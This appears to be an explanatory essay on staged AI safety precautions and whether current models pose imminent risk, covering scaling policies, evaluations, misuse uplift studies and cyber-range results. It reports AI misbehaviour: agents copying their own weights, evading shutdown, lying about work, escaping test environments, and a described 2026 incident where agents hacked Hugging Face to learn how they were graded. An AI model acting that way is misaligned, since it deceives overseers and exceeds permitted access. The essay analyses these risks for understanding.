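# Staging AI safety precautions as capabilities grow, and whether current systems pose an imminent risk

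## AI systems, their dangers and the idea of staged precautions

Staged precautions are safety measures that become stricter as artificial intelligence (AI) systems become more capable. Proponents hold that light measures are enough for weak systems, but that strict ones must be ready before a dangerous system exists. AI companies have largely adopted this approach, at least on paper. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated a document describing how they would manage risks as their models grew more capable, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review drawing on more than 100 experts.

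The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing computer code, summarising documents and answering chemistry questions. The frontier has no fixed boundary. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference, define it by what systems can do and set no minimum for model size or computing power. They add that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions people give a model. For example, a model can do more when it can run commands on a company's servers than when it is confined to a chat window.

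### From training to release

Developers first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and other data. They use it to train a neural network, which consists of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The training software repeatedly adjusts these strengths, called weights, to reduce the network's errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The next stage, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists some of the aims in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*: solving science problems, writing code, and behaving as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

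Developers then connect the model to filters, a web browser and other software. They often turn it into an agent, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. Their own staff use it first. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before public release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. At release, a company can keep the weights on its own servers and give customers access to the model over the internet, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and nobody can recall.

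METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a nonprofit that tests frontier models, argues that AI models, unlike cars and toys, can be dangerous before they are released. A crash test protects the people who will ride in the car, but a powerful model can harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company.

During training, a model may already pursue aims that its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. The trained weights are a file, and anyone who steals a copy has the model. METR points out that this makes training harder to undo than use. A company can end its customers' misuse of a model by withdrawing it, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the file exists. When a company uses a model internally, an employee might also misuse it in secret, or an agent working on the company's systems might sabotage research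 or copy its own weights to outside machines. Public release lets many more people try to misuse the model, and open weights make its protections easier to remove. METR was reasoning in January 2025 about what powerful systems could do, and cited no incident. Theft is the least speculative of these risks, since it requires only that the file be valuable and that someone be able to steal it.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

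There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts as a "catastrophe". In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. Qiao and colleagues reserve the term for widespread harm that is difficult to reverse and may threaten humanity's long-term survival. The choice of definition affects arguments about how close a catastrophe is. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would meet Anthropic's damage threshold but could easily fall short of Qiao and colleagues' definition if the economy recovered.

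Four cases take up most of the discussion:

- Biological and chemical weapons. A small group with little training wants to make a contagious pathogen, and a model supplies the laboratory guidance that would otherwise take an expert.
- Cyberattacks. Criminals use a model to find an unknown flaw in the software behind a country's banks, and shut the banks down.
- Loss of control over AI systems. An agent copies itself onto servers around the world, as computer worms do, and carries on with a task after its owners have tried to stop it.
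- Runaway automation of AI research. AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones again, faster than people can check the results.

Weapons and cyberattacks need a person who means harm. Loss of control does not.

Runaway automation is the extreme form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the full version as a system designing and developing its own successor without human involvement. The harm is indirect: if each generation arrives sooner than the last, people have less time to test it, and a fault in one generation's aims might pass into the next. Kaplan holds that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because so much is still uncertain about whether models will pursue the aims people intend. In December 2025, OpenAI described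 recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

AI research is already partly automated. In May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, though people still chose most of the goals. One objection is that choosing the right problem is the part of research that matters, so automating the rest will not set off runaway progress. Anthropic answers that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this work well. It concedes that today's training methods may never produce good research judgement. Anthropic, which sells Claude, also warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity.

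### Evaluations and safeguards

An evaluation tests what a model can do, where it is vulnerable and what harm could follow. Some evaluations resemble exams, while in red teaming, specialists attack a model as a hostile user would, looking for ways to misuse it. Anthropic's 2023 policy is an example of using test results to trigger action. The company gave a model tasks it would need to master to gather resources and survive on its own in the outside world if nobody tried to stop it. The company counted success on half of them as an early sign of dangerous autonomy.

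Such a test can show that a model has an ability more reliably than it can show that the model lacks it. As Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a model that doesn't show an ability in the test may show it in a slightly different setting or after some cheap further improvement. Anthropic allowed for this by counting an ability as present if post-training could bring it out for less than 1% of the model's training cost. Developers can also add a safety buffer by setting the test's alarm threshold below the dangerous level of ability. Bengio and colleagues want large buffers for as long as the tests remain crude.

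Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in controlled tests than in real work. The report also found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed. So a model's score on virology questions, whether high or low, does not establish whether it could guide someone through real laboratory work.

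A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict who may use it, monitor what users do, and protect the weights against theft. Users still sometimes get past refusals by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, so developers combine several safeguards. Which ones help depends on where the danger arises. For example, protecting the weights does not prevent misuse by paying customers, and someone running a stolen copy is not subject to the filters on the public service.

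### The comparison with laboratory biosafety

The staged approach borrows from microbiology, where more dangerous pathogens require stricter containment. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US government's office for health emergencies, describes four levels. Level 1 is for microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, and requires no special equipment. Level 2, for moderate risks, adds self-closing doors that lock, eye-washing stations and a way to decontaminate waste. At level 3, for agents that can spread through the air and kill, researchers do every experiment inside a biosafety cabinet, and air flows from the hallway into the laboratory. Level 4 is for life-threatening airborne infections that have no vaccine or therapy. Staff work in an isolated zone, and either wear full-body suits with their own air supply or do all the work inside closed cabinets. A risk assessment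 of both the microbe and the procedure determines the level for each experiment.

For AI, a model's capabilities correspond to the pathogen and safeguards correspond to containment. The approach is attractive because it spares a school laboratory from buying air-supplied suits but requires them before anyone opens a level 4 sample. The lack of a vaccine is part of what puts a disease in level 4, so the rating depends on the world's defences as well as on the microbe. Anthropic's 2023 policy likewise allowed a model to move down a level if defences against biological or cyber attack improved.

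The comparison with biosafety is weaker when it comes to what people know in advance. The US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, sets out the main hazards of specific pathogens and recommends precautions against them. Even level 1 is for "well-characterized agents", according to the manual's definitions, which are reproduced in the University of Delaware's *Biosafety Levels*. There is no comparable description of a model still in training. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, told governments at the summit in Britain that the general trend of improvement was predictable, but the moment at which a model acquires a particular skill was not. He compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of sprouting a rocket booster. Level 4 laboratories also handle pathogens that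 exist today, while the upper levels of an AI scheme describe systems that nobody has yet built. Anthropic described this in its policy as "building the airplane while flying it", and in its announcement predicted frequent revision, in contrast to the relatively stable biosafety rules.

This is a difference of degree. In the biosafety manual, the entry on one pathogen serves as a starting point for assessing a similar one, and developers can likewise use last year's model to assess this year's. METR wants them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it and to test earlier than they do now. But that reasoning fails when a skill appears abruptly, and models, unlike microbes, can behave differently because they are being tested.

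### The first proposals, in 2023

The idea reached a wide public through an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies would not agree to it. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, had signed by 29 March (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*), and the count later passed 31,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, refused to sign. In an essay for TIME, he called the pause better than nothing but far too little,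 and warned that the crucial thresholds might not be obvious in advance. No pause followed, though calls to slow down have since come from inside the industry, including one from Amodei noted in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy from a major AI company to tie safeguards to capabilities. It drew on a proposal by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models' capabilities. Anthropic (2026) lists seven later versions of the policy. In October, 25 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, posted a paper on extreme AI risks that *Science* published the following May. They mainly proposed government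 rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on such rules. Until the rules existed, companies were to make if-then commitments, which are promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability.

### Where the disagreement lies

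Anthropic judged in September 2023 that its best model, Claude 2, did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. It saw a real risk that the next generation would, and expected its stricter rules to apply within a year or two. The signatories of the March letter had looked at models of about the same strength and asked for an immediate halt. People still disagree about the same questions, namely how dangerous AI systems are now, how long it will be until they are more dangerous, and what should be done at each stage.

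Whether current AI models are dangerous is a separate question from when precautions should start. Someone who thinks current models are harmless may still want strict measures started today if a safeguard takes two years to build and a dangerous model is one year away.

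## What it means for current systems to pose an imminent risk

Someone who calls today's AI dangerous could be making any of four claims:

- A current model could cause a catastrophe. It has the necessary skills, whether or not anyone ever puts them to that use.
- A current model probably will cause a catastrophe.
- A current model adds to a risk that exists anyway. Terrorists and criminals were around before chatbots, and the model makes some of them more likely to succeed.
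- A successor due within months could cause a catastrophe, even if nothing available today could.

A model that will probably cause a catastrophe must be able to cause one, but being able to doesn't make it likely. A model with the skills to shut down a country's banks might sit on a well-guarded server and never do it. A model can also add a little to the risk without making a new attack possible, for example by saving an expert poisoner a week of reading.

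Public warnings tend not to separate these claims clearly. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports two warnings from Anthropic in September 2026. Amodei warned that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Amodei was describing what a successor could do, while Hubinger's estimate covers a period in which many generations of models will be released and replaced. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, but the estimate is also compatible with almost no risk in the first year. Franzen is not very worried about extinction, and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

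Claims about "current" systems also go out of date. *Current AI Models Seem Sufficient for Low-Risk, Beneficial AI*, a forum post from ChatGPT's early days, judged it unlikely that existing models could or would take over the world. Even researchers who expected rapid progress did not seem to disagree. That judgment may have been right, but it was about models that could handle only a few thousand words at a time.

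A workable definition of imminent risk is a non-negligible chance of catastrophe from systems that exist now or will exist within months, given the safeguards in force. Under this definition, catastrophe need not be probable, but a system's ability to cause harm is not enough by itself. California's SB 53 also uses the phrase "imminent risk", for incidents that companies must report urgently.

### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about "imminent"

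Suppose two officials agree that there is a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next year, but only one calls the risk imminent. They may have different catastrophes in mind. If the catastrophe kills 5,000 people, a 0.1% chance amounts to five expected deaths. If it kills everyone, the same chance amounts to more than eight million. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses this arithmetic to explain why even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth the effort. He writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he was not sure how worried to be and the stakes were so high.

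The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such calculations in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. For an AI catastrophe, there is no record of similar events and no precise model, and people's estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to treat 0.1% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk, since someone who cannot tell whether the chance is 0.01% or 10% has not shown that it is negligible.

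Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 was given about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements effectively ruled it out. But a speculative risk can still be serious, and astronomers were right to keep measuring. Unlike a misalignment catastrophe, a possible asteroid impact has a date known in advance.

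The officials may also disagree about what calling a risk imminent would permit. A small chance of harm is enough if the label leads to a security review, but many people will want much stronger evidence if it leads to a ban. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues the essay, that a restriction needs more justification when it comes before any harm, when it falls on companies other than the wrongdoers, and when it bypasses normal lawmaking. Someone who accepts that standard could agree with every forecast above and still refuse to call the risk imminent.

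### The added risk from misuse

Misuse is easier to analyse, because the risk breaks down into factors. The risk that a model adds to what would exist without it is its marginal risk. The increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model is called uplift. Then:

added catastrophes per year = serious attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × rise in each attempt's chance of success

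In an example with invented numbers, twenty groups a year seriously attempt a catastrophic attack. Without AI, each has a 0.1% chance of success, which gives 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 catastrophes a year, or one every 50 years. With a model's full help, the chance is 1%, but only 10% of the groups get past the safeguards and receive that help. The model therefore adds 20 × 0.1 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.018 catastrophes a year. This nearly doubles the risk, even though 18 of the 20 groups get no help from the model and the other two still fail 99% of the time.

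Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal:

| Invented case | Expected catastrophes per year |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.020 |
| AI, with 10% of groups getting past the safeguards | 0.038 |
| The same, but only 1% get past | 0.022 |
| The same, but all of them get past | 0.200 |
| 10% get past, and the model tempts ten more groups to try | 0.057 |
| 10% get past, and defenders use AI to halve every group's chance of success | 0.019 |

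In the last case, attackers still gain from the model, but the world is slightly safer than it was without AI. The calculation crudely treats the factors as independent, but groups skilled enough to get past the safeguards may also need the least help.

Nobody has a good count of serious attempts. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. Catastrophic attacks have been rare, which someone could cite as a reason to expect few attempts. One can reply that they may be rare partly because they are hard, and that a good model makes them easier.

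On safeguards, these two sceptics agree more with the alarmed side than with the companies. They think training a model to refuse harmful requests will never work well, because the harm often depends on facts the model does not have. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or a scam. For an open-weight model, the share of attackers who get past its refusals could be close to 100%.

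Sceptics of imminent risk disagree with the alarmed side mainly about uplift, meaning how much a model helps an attacker, and about defences outside the model. Information about bioweapons is already widely available online, so they regard bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk. People who worry about uplift answer that a patient tutor who can explain why an experiment failed is more useful than documents alone. Researchers have begun to test whether models can act as such tutors.

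Marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. If either company withdraws its model, attackers will use the other one, so each can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, even though the two together add 0.018 catastrophes a year. A company deciding whether to release a model will look at the risk that model adds, but a government should also look at the risk all the models add together.

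### The sceptical case, and what has happened to it

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect it to transform society, but over decades and under human control.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, starts partly from the premise that capability is not power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. The essay accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but argues that people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. The methods are mostly ordinary engineering, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit.

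This is true, since a model with no network connection cannot attack a bank, but it only helps if companies actually restrict access. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, but maintain that known methods would have prevented the attack. If so, the premise is still correct about what engineers can do, but it was wrong to count on companies doing it.

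Another premise is that adoption is slow. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factories first had to reorganise around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly designed system to fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with major ones. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as expecting even recursive self-improvement to follow these patterns.

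*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, objects that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and AI companies have little reason to wait before using their own models.

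Slow adoption is a weak argument against imminent risk because, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in May 2026, an attacker can use AI without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They say that their argument about slow adoption was about jobs, and that their case on misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Adoption also has little bearing on accidents inside an AI company. In 2025 they thought that risks came mainly from deployment, but they now say that they paid too little attention to development and testing. The journalist Derek Thompson, who calls their essay "one of the best and wisest pieces of writing" on AI, agrees with them about the economy but is much more pessimistic about cyberattacks and biological weapons. His position seems reasonable, since slow adoption makes sudden mass unemployment less likely but does little to prevent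 a cyberattack.

The remaining premise is that defences adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences placed where an attacker has to act. Email filters can catch a scam whether a person or an AI wrote it, and controls on dangerous materials can stop a bioterrorist whether or not they used a chatbot. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals exploit them.

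Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their minds most about cybersecurity. In September 2026 they wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at it. They now find it plausible that better agents will give attackers the advantage, and they think the evidence justifies urgent action. They have not extended this view to every danger, and still want society to identify specific risks, such as biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each.

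They also think they were right to predict that dangerous behaviour would become visible while it was still fairly harmless. The agents involved in the 2026 incidents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is only somewhat reassuring, because agents that hid their traces well would be less likely to appear in the evidence.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, argues directly that AI companies are "not very close" to building a system that could threaten humanity. It grants that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, and that building one before solving this would be extremely risky. It holds, however, that there is plenty of time. The argument has four main supports:

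- Making models larger and training them on more data had stopped paying off as it once did, and the newer methods mostly helped with mathematics, science and coding.
- In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.
- There was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research, even at the level of a human technician.
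- Existing systems were narrow, so any harm they did would stay within particular domains.

The claim about AI research no longer holds for later models. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. People still choose most of the goals, but technicians also mostly carry out goals that others choose.

The view that progress has stalled is also out of date. Brookings listed long-term planning among the weaknesses of current models. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's report that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They often challenge such announcements, and they criticised Google for calling a prompt of many thousands of lines a "single prompt" and for not releasing the code. But they still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

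The survey may still be right about general intelligence, but it does not support the conclusion Brookings draws from it. The researchers answered a question about whether scaling would produce general intelligence, not about whether a less general system could be dangerous.

### Narrow systems and close successors

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of an expert who wants to develop a new bioweapon. The expert needs a model that is good at biology, even if it can't run a business or load a dishwasher. The same goes for large cyberattacks. AI progress has been uneven, with models far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others. If this continues, the first danger to society as a whole will probably come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest.

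This is a strong reply to Brookings. A pandemic would fall within one "domain" but could still do widespread harm. Kapoor and Narayanan's admission that they underplayed this unevenness, and so misjudged cybersecurity, also supports the reply. But it shows only that a narrow system could be dangerous, not that any existing model has reached a dangerous level of capability in biology or that attackers would succeed with its help. Transformer also accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on general intelligence. After the Hugging Face attack, that concession looks too broad, at least for small losses of control.

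The rest of the case for worry is that dangerous systems may arrive soon. In an interview in November 2026, Paul Christiano, whose ideas helped shape Anthropic's first safety policy, gave a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, notes that the estimate assumes nobody slows development. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He also thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control such a system.

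Multiplying these figures would not give the chance of a disaster, because developers can combine approaches and a system that could overthrow a government might not try. The one-in-three estimate is also a personal judgement of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. But even a tenth of that estimate would mean a chance of about 3% that such a system exists within a year, which is hard to dismiss.

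AI Futures Project objects to the idea that society can put off preparing for risks that are speculative or not yet immediate. In 2025, the group forecast that AI would start to improve itself in a runaway loop within 2 to 10 years. At the far end of that range, the risk would not be imminent in 2026 in any ordinary sense of the word.

### Three hard cases

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra might be the first to reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. According to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, OpenAI delayed Astra's release and paused internal uses that did not meet stricter security standards. A model like this might well be able to cause a catastrophe, but if it is behind strong safeguards, it poses an imminent risk under the definition above only if there is a non-negligible chance that those safeguards will fail.

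That chance has to include theft. In the invented example, safeguards that let only 1% of groups through reduce the added risk to 0.0018 catastrophes a year. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone steals the model at the start of the year and passes it to every group, which would raise the added risk to 0.18. The average is then about 0.011, six times the figure without theft. Most of that risk comes from possible theft, so even a company with excellent filters can be left with a large risk if its security is weak.

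If anyone can download and modify a harmless model's weights, the risk from releasing it depends largely on why the model is harmless. If its weights contain the knowledge needed to help with an attack but it refuses to help, a user who removes the refusals has a dangerous model, perhaps within days. The original release then creates an imminent risk, because the modified model "will exist within months". If the model lacks the knowledge, somebody has to add it, which may be expensive or require data that is hard to get. Even then, the developer cannot take the weights back, so it is betting that nobody will find a cheaper way to add the knowledge later.

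Narayanan and Kapoor still favour open models, because such models spread power and give defenders good tools. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they admit that open models might make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one ever arrives. A fair test of a particular release would compare the modified model with what attackers can already get and count the benefit to defenders.

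Finally, a badly behaved model may be too weak to do much damage. An agent that lies about its work and tries but fails to break out of its test environment poses little imminent risk by itself, but it is evidence about its successors. If developers cannot correct the behaviour, a more skilled model may behave the same way and succeed. Kapoor and Narayanan read the 2026 incidents mainly as failures of security and would put additional funding into controlling agents. Much of the AI safety community reads them as failures of alignment that will get harder to fix as agents learn to reason covertly.

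The two readings lead to different forecasts. If security is the main problem, better controls could keep the next model about as harmless as this one. If alignment is the main problem, the present model's weakness protects people, and that protection will shrink with each new release. The harm a weak model can do also depends on how it is deployed. One clumsy agent with no passwords can do very little, but a company may run hundreds of copies at once and give them access to its own systems.

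## Whether current models give attackers dangerous help

Researchers can measure uplift more directly than the other factors that determine the risk from misuse. In biology, they give some people a model and others only the internet, then give both groups the same tasks. In cybersecurity, a model can carry out much of an attack by itself, so testers often have it attack a simulated network and see how far it gets.

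### Novices with and without a model

Models help novices a great deal on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computer-based task each, with or without models. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

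Experts using the internet but no AI had also answered four of the problem sets, and novices with models outscored them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the novices' extra time may explain part of their lead. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the virus itself was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic,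 Google and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by about two and a half.

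Too few people finished for the trial to settle the question. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Partial progress is more informative. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step, and this group learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Pooling the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

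Even the top of that range is far below the tenfold rise in the invented example about terrorist groups. In that example, a model that made each group 2.6 times as likely to succeed would add about 0.003 catastrophes a year instead of 0.018.

### Why good written answers may not help in the laboratory

Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the much larger effect on written tests cannot be due to better models. One likely reason is that experts write the questions for written tests, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, and judge whether the answer makes sense. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials.

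Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples free of contamination or seeing whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Novices may also use models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to them. But those who used the models more were no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone may not improve novices' results.

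These results fit the common sceptical argument that knowledge is not the main obstacle to a biological attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the models then available to the public did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed. It pointed out that an attack takes more than information, because nobody is harmed until someone has physically made, tested and released something. The trial supports this for beginners, though it also shows how much they can do with the internet alone, since five novices completed the core tasks that way. They were still a long way from making a weapon, because the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the steps.

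The argument is weaker for people with some training. A biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, so the same model may help a biologist more than a beginner. Hong and colleagues suggest this as a reason their results differ from demonstrations in which AI sped up trained researchers' work. They also warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer systems built for biology make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

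### What experts thought the risk would be

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. It asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

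Over ten years, 0.3% a year adds up to about a 3% chance of such an epidemic, and 1.5% a year to about 14%.

Most of the experts did not expect models to reach that level on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. Zhang and colleagues cite a result on the same test in which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

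Taken at face value, this means the yearly risk had already risen fivefold. But novices in the laboratory trial, which included o3 among its models, did not clearly benefit. A separate panel of specialists and forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. They overestimated both how easy the work was and how much the models would help. The 1.5% figure may therefore be too high for beginners using o3, though it could be about right, or too low, for trained people using later models.

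The absence of such an epidemic so far is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even if the risk were 1.5% a year, there would be a 97% chance of two years without one. People have tried to misuse models, however. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the biological cases as efforts to misuse Claude for research.

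The best direct evidence in biology is that mid-2025 models gave beginners modest help, and probably did not triple their chances of completing a typical laboratory task. That falls well short of showing that a current model would let a beginner make a weapon. The case for worry rests more on people with some training and on models released since the trial, but these experiments provide little evidence about either.

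### Attacks on simulated networks

The evidence is stronger in cybersecurity, where turning a good answer into a successful attack requires no laboratory work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

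AISI then built harder networks. It spent five months on the hardest, called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. An American security firm helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate way in. The models had to work out for themselves how to gain administrative control of the research systems.

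AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both of these OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and the costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
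| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which implies with 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network. These attempts don't measure its success rate on other networks.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyberattacks, which OpenAI defines partly as the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

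The test differed from a real attack in several ways, some of which made it easier:

- The models' safeguards were off. The results therefore show what someone could do after stealing a model or getting past its protections, and not what an ordinary customer could do.
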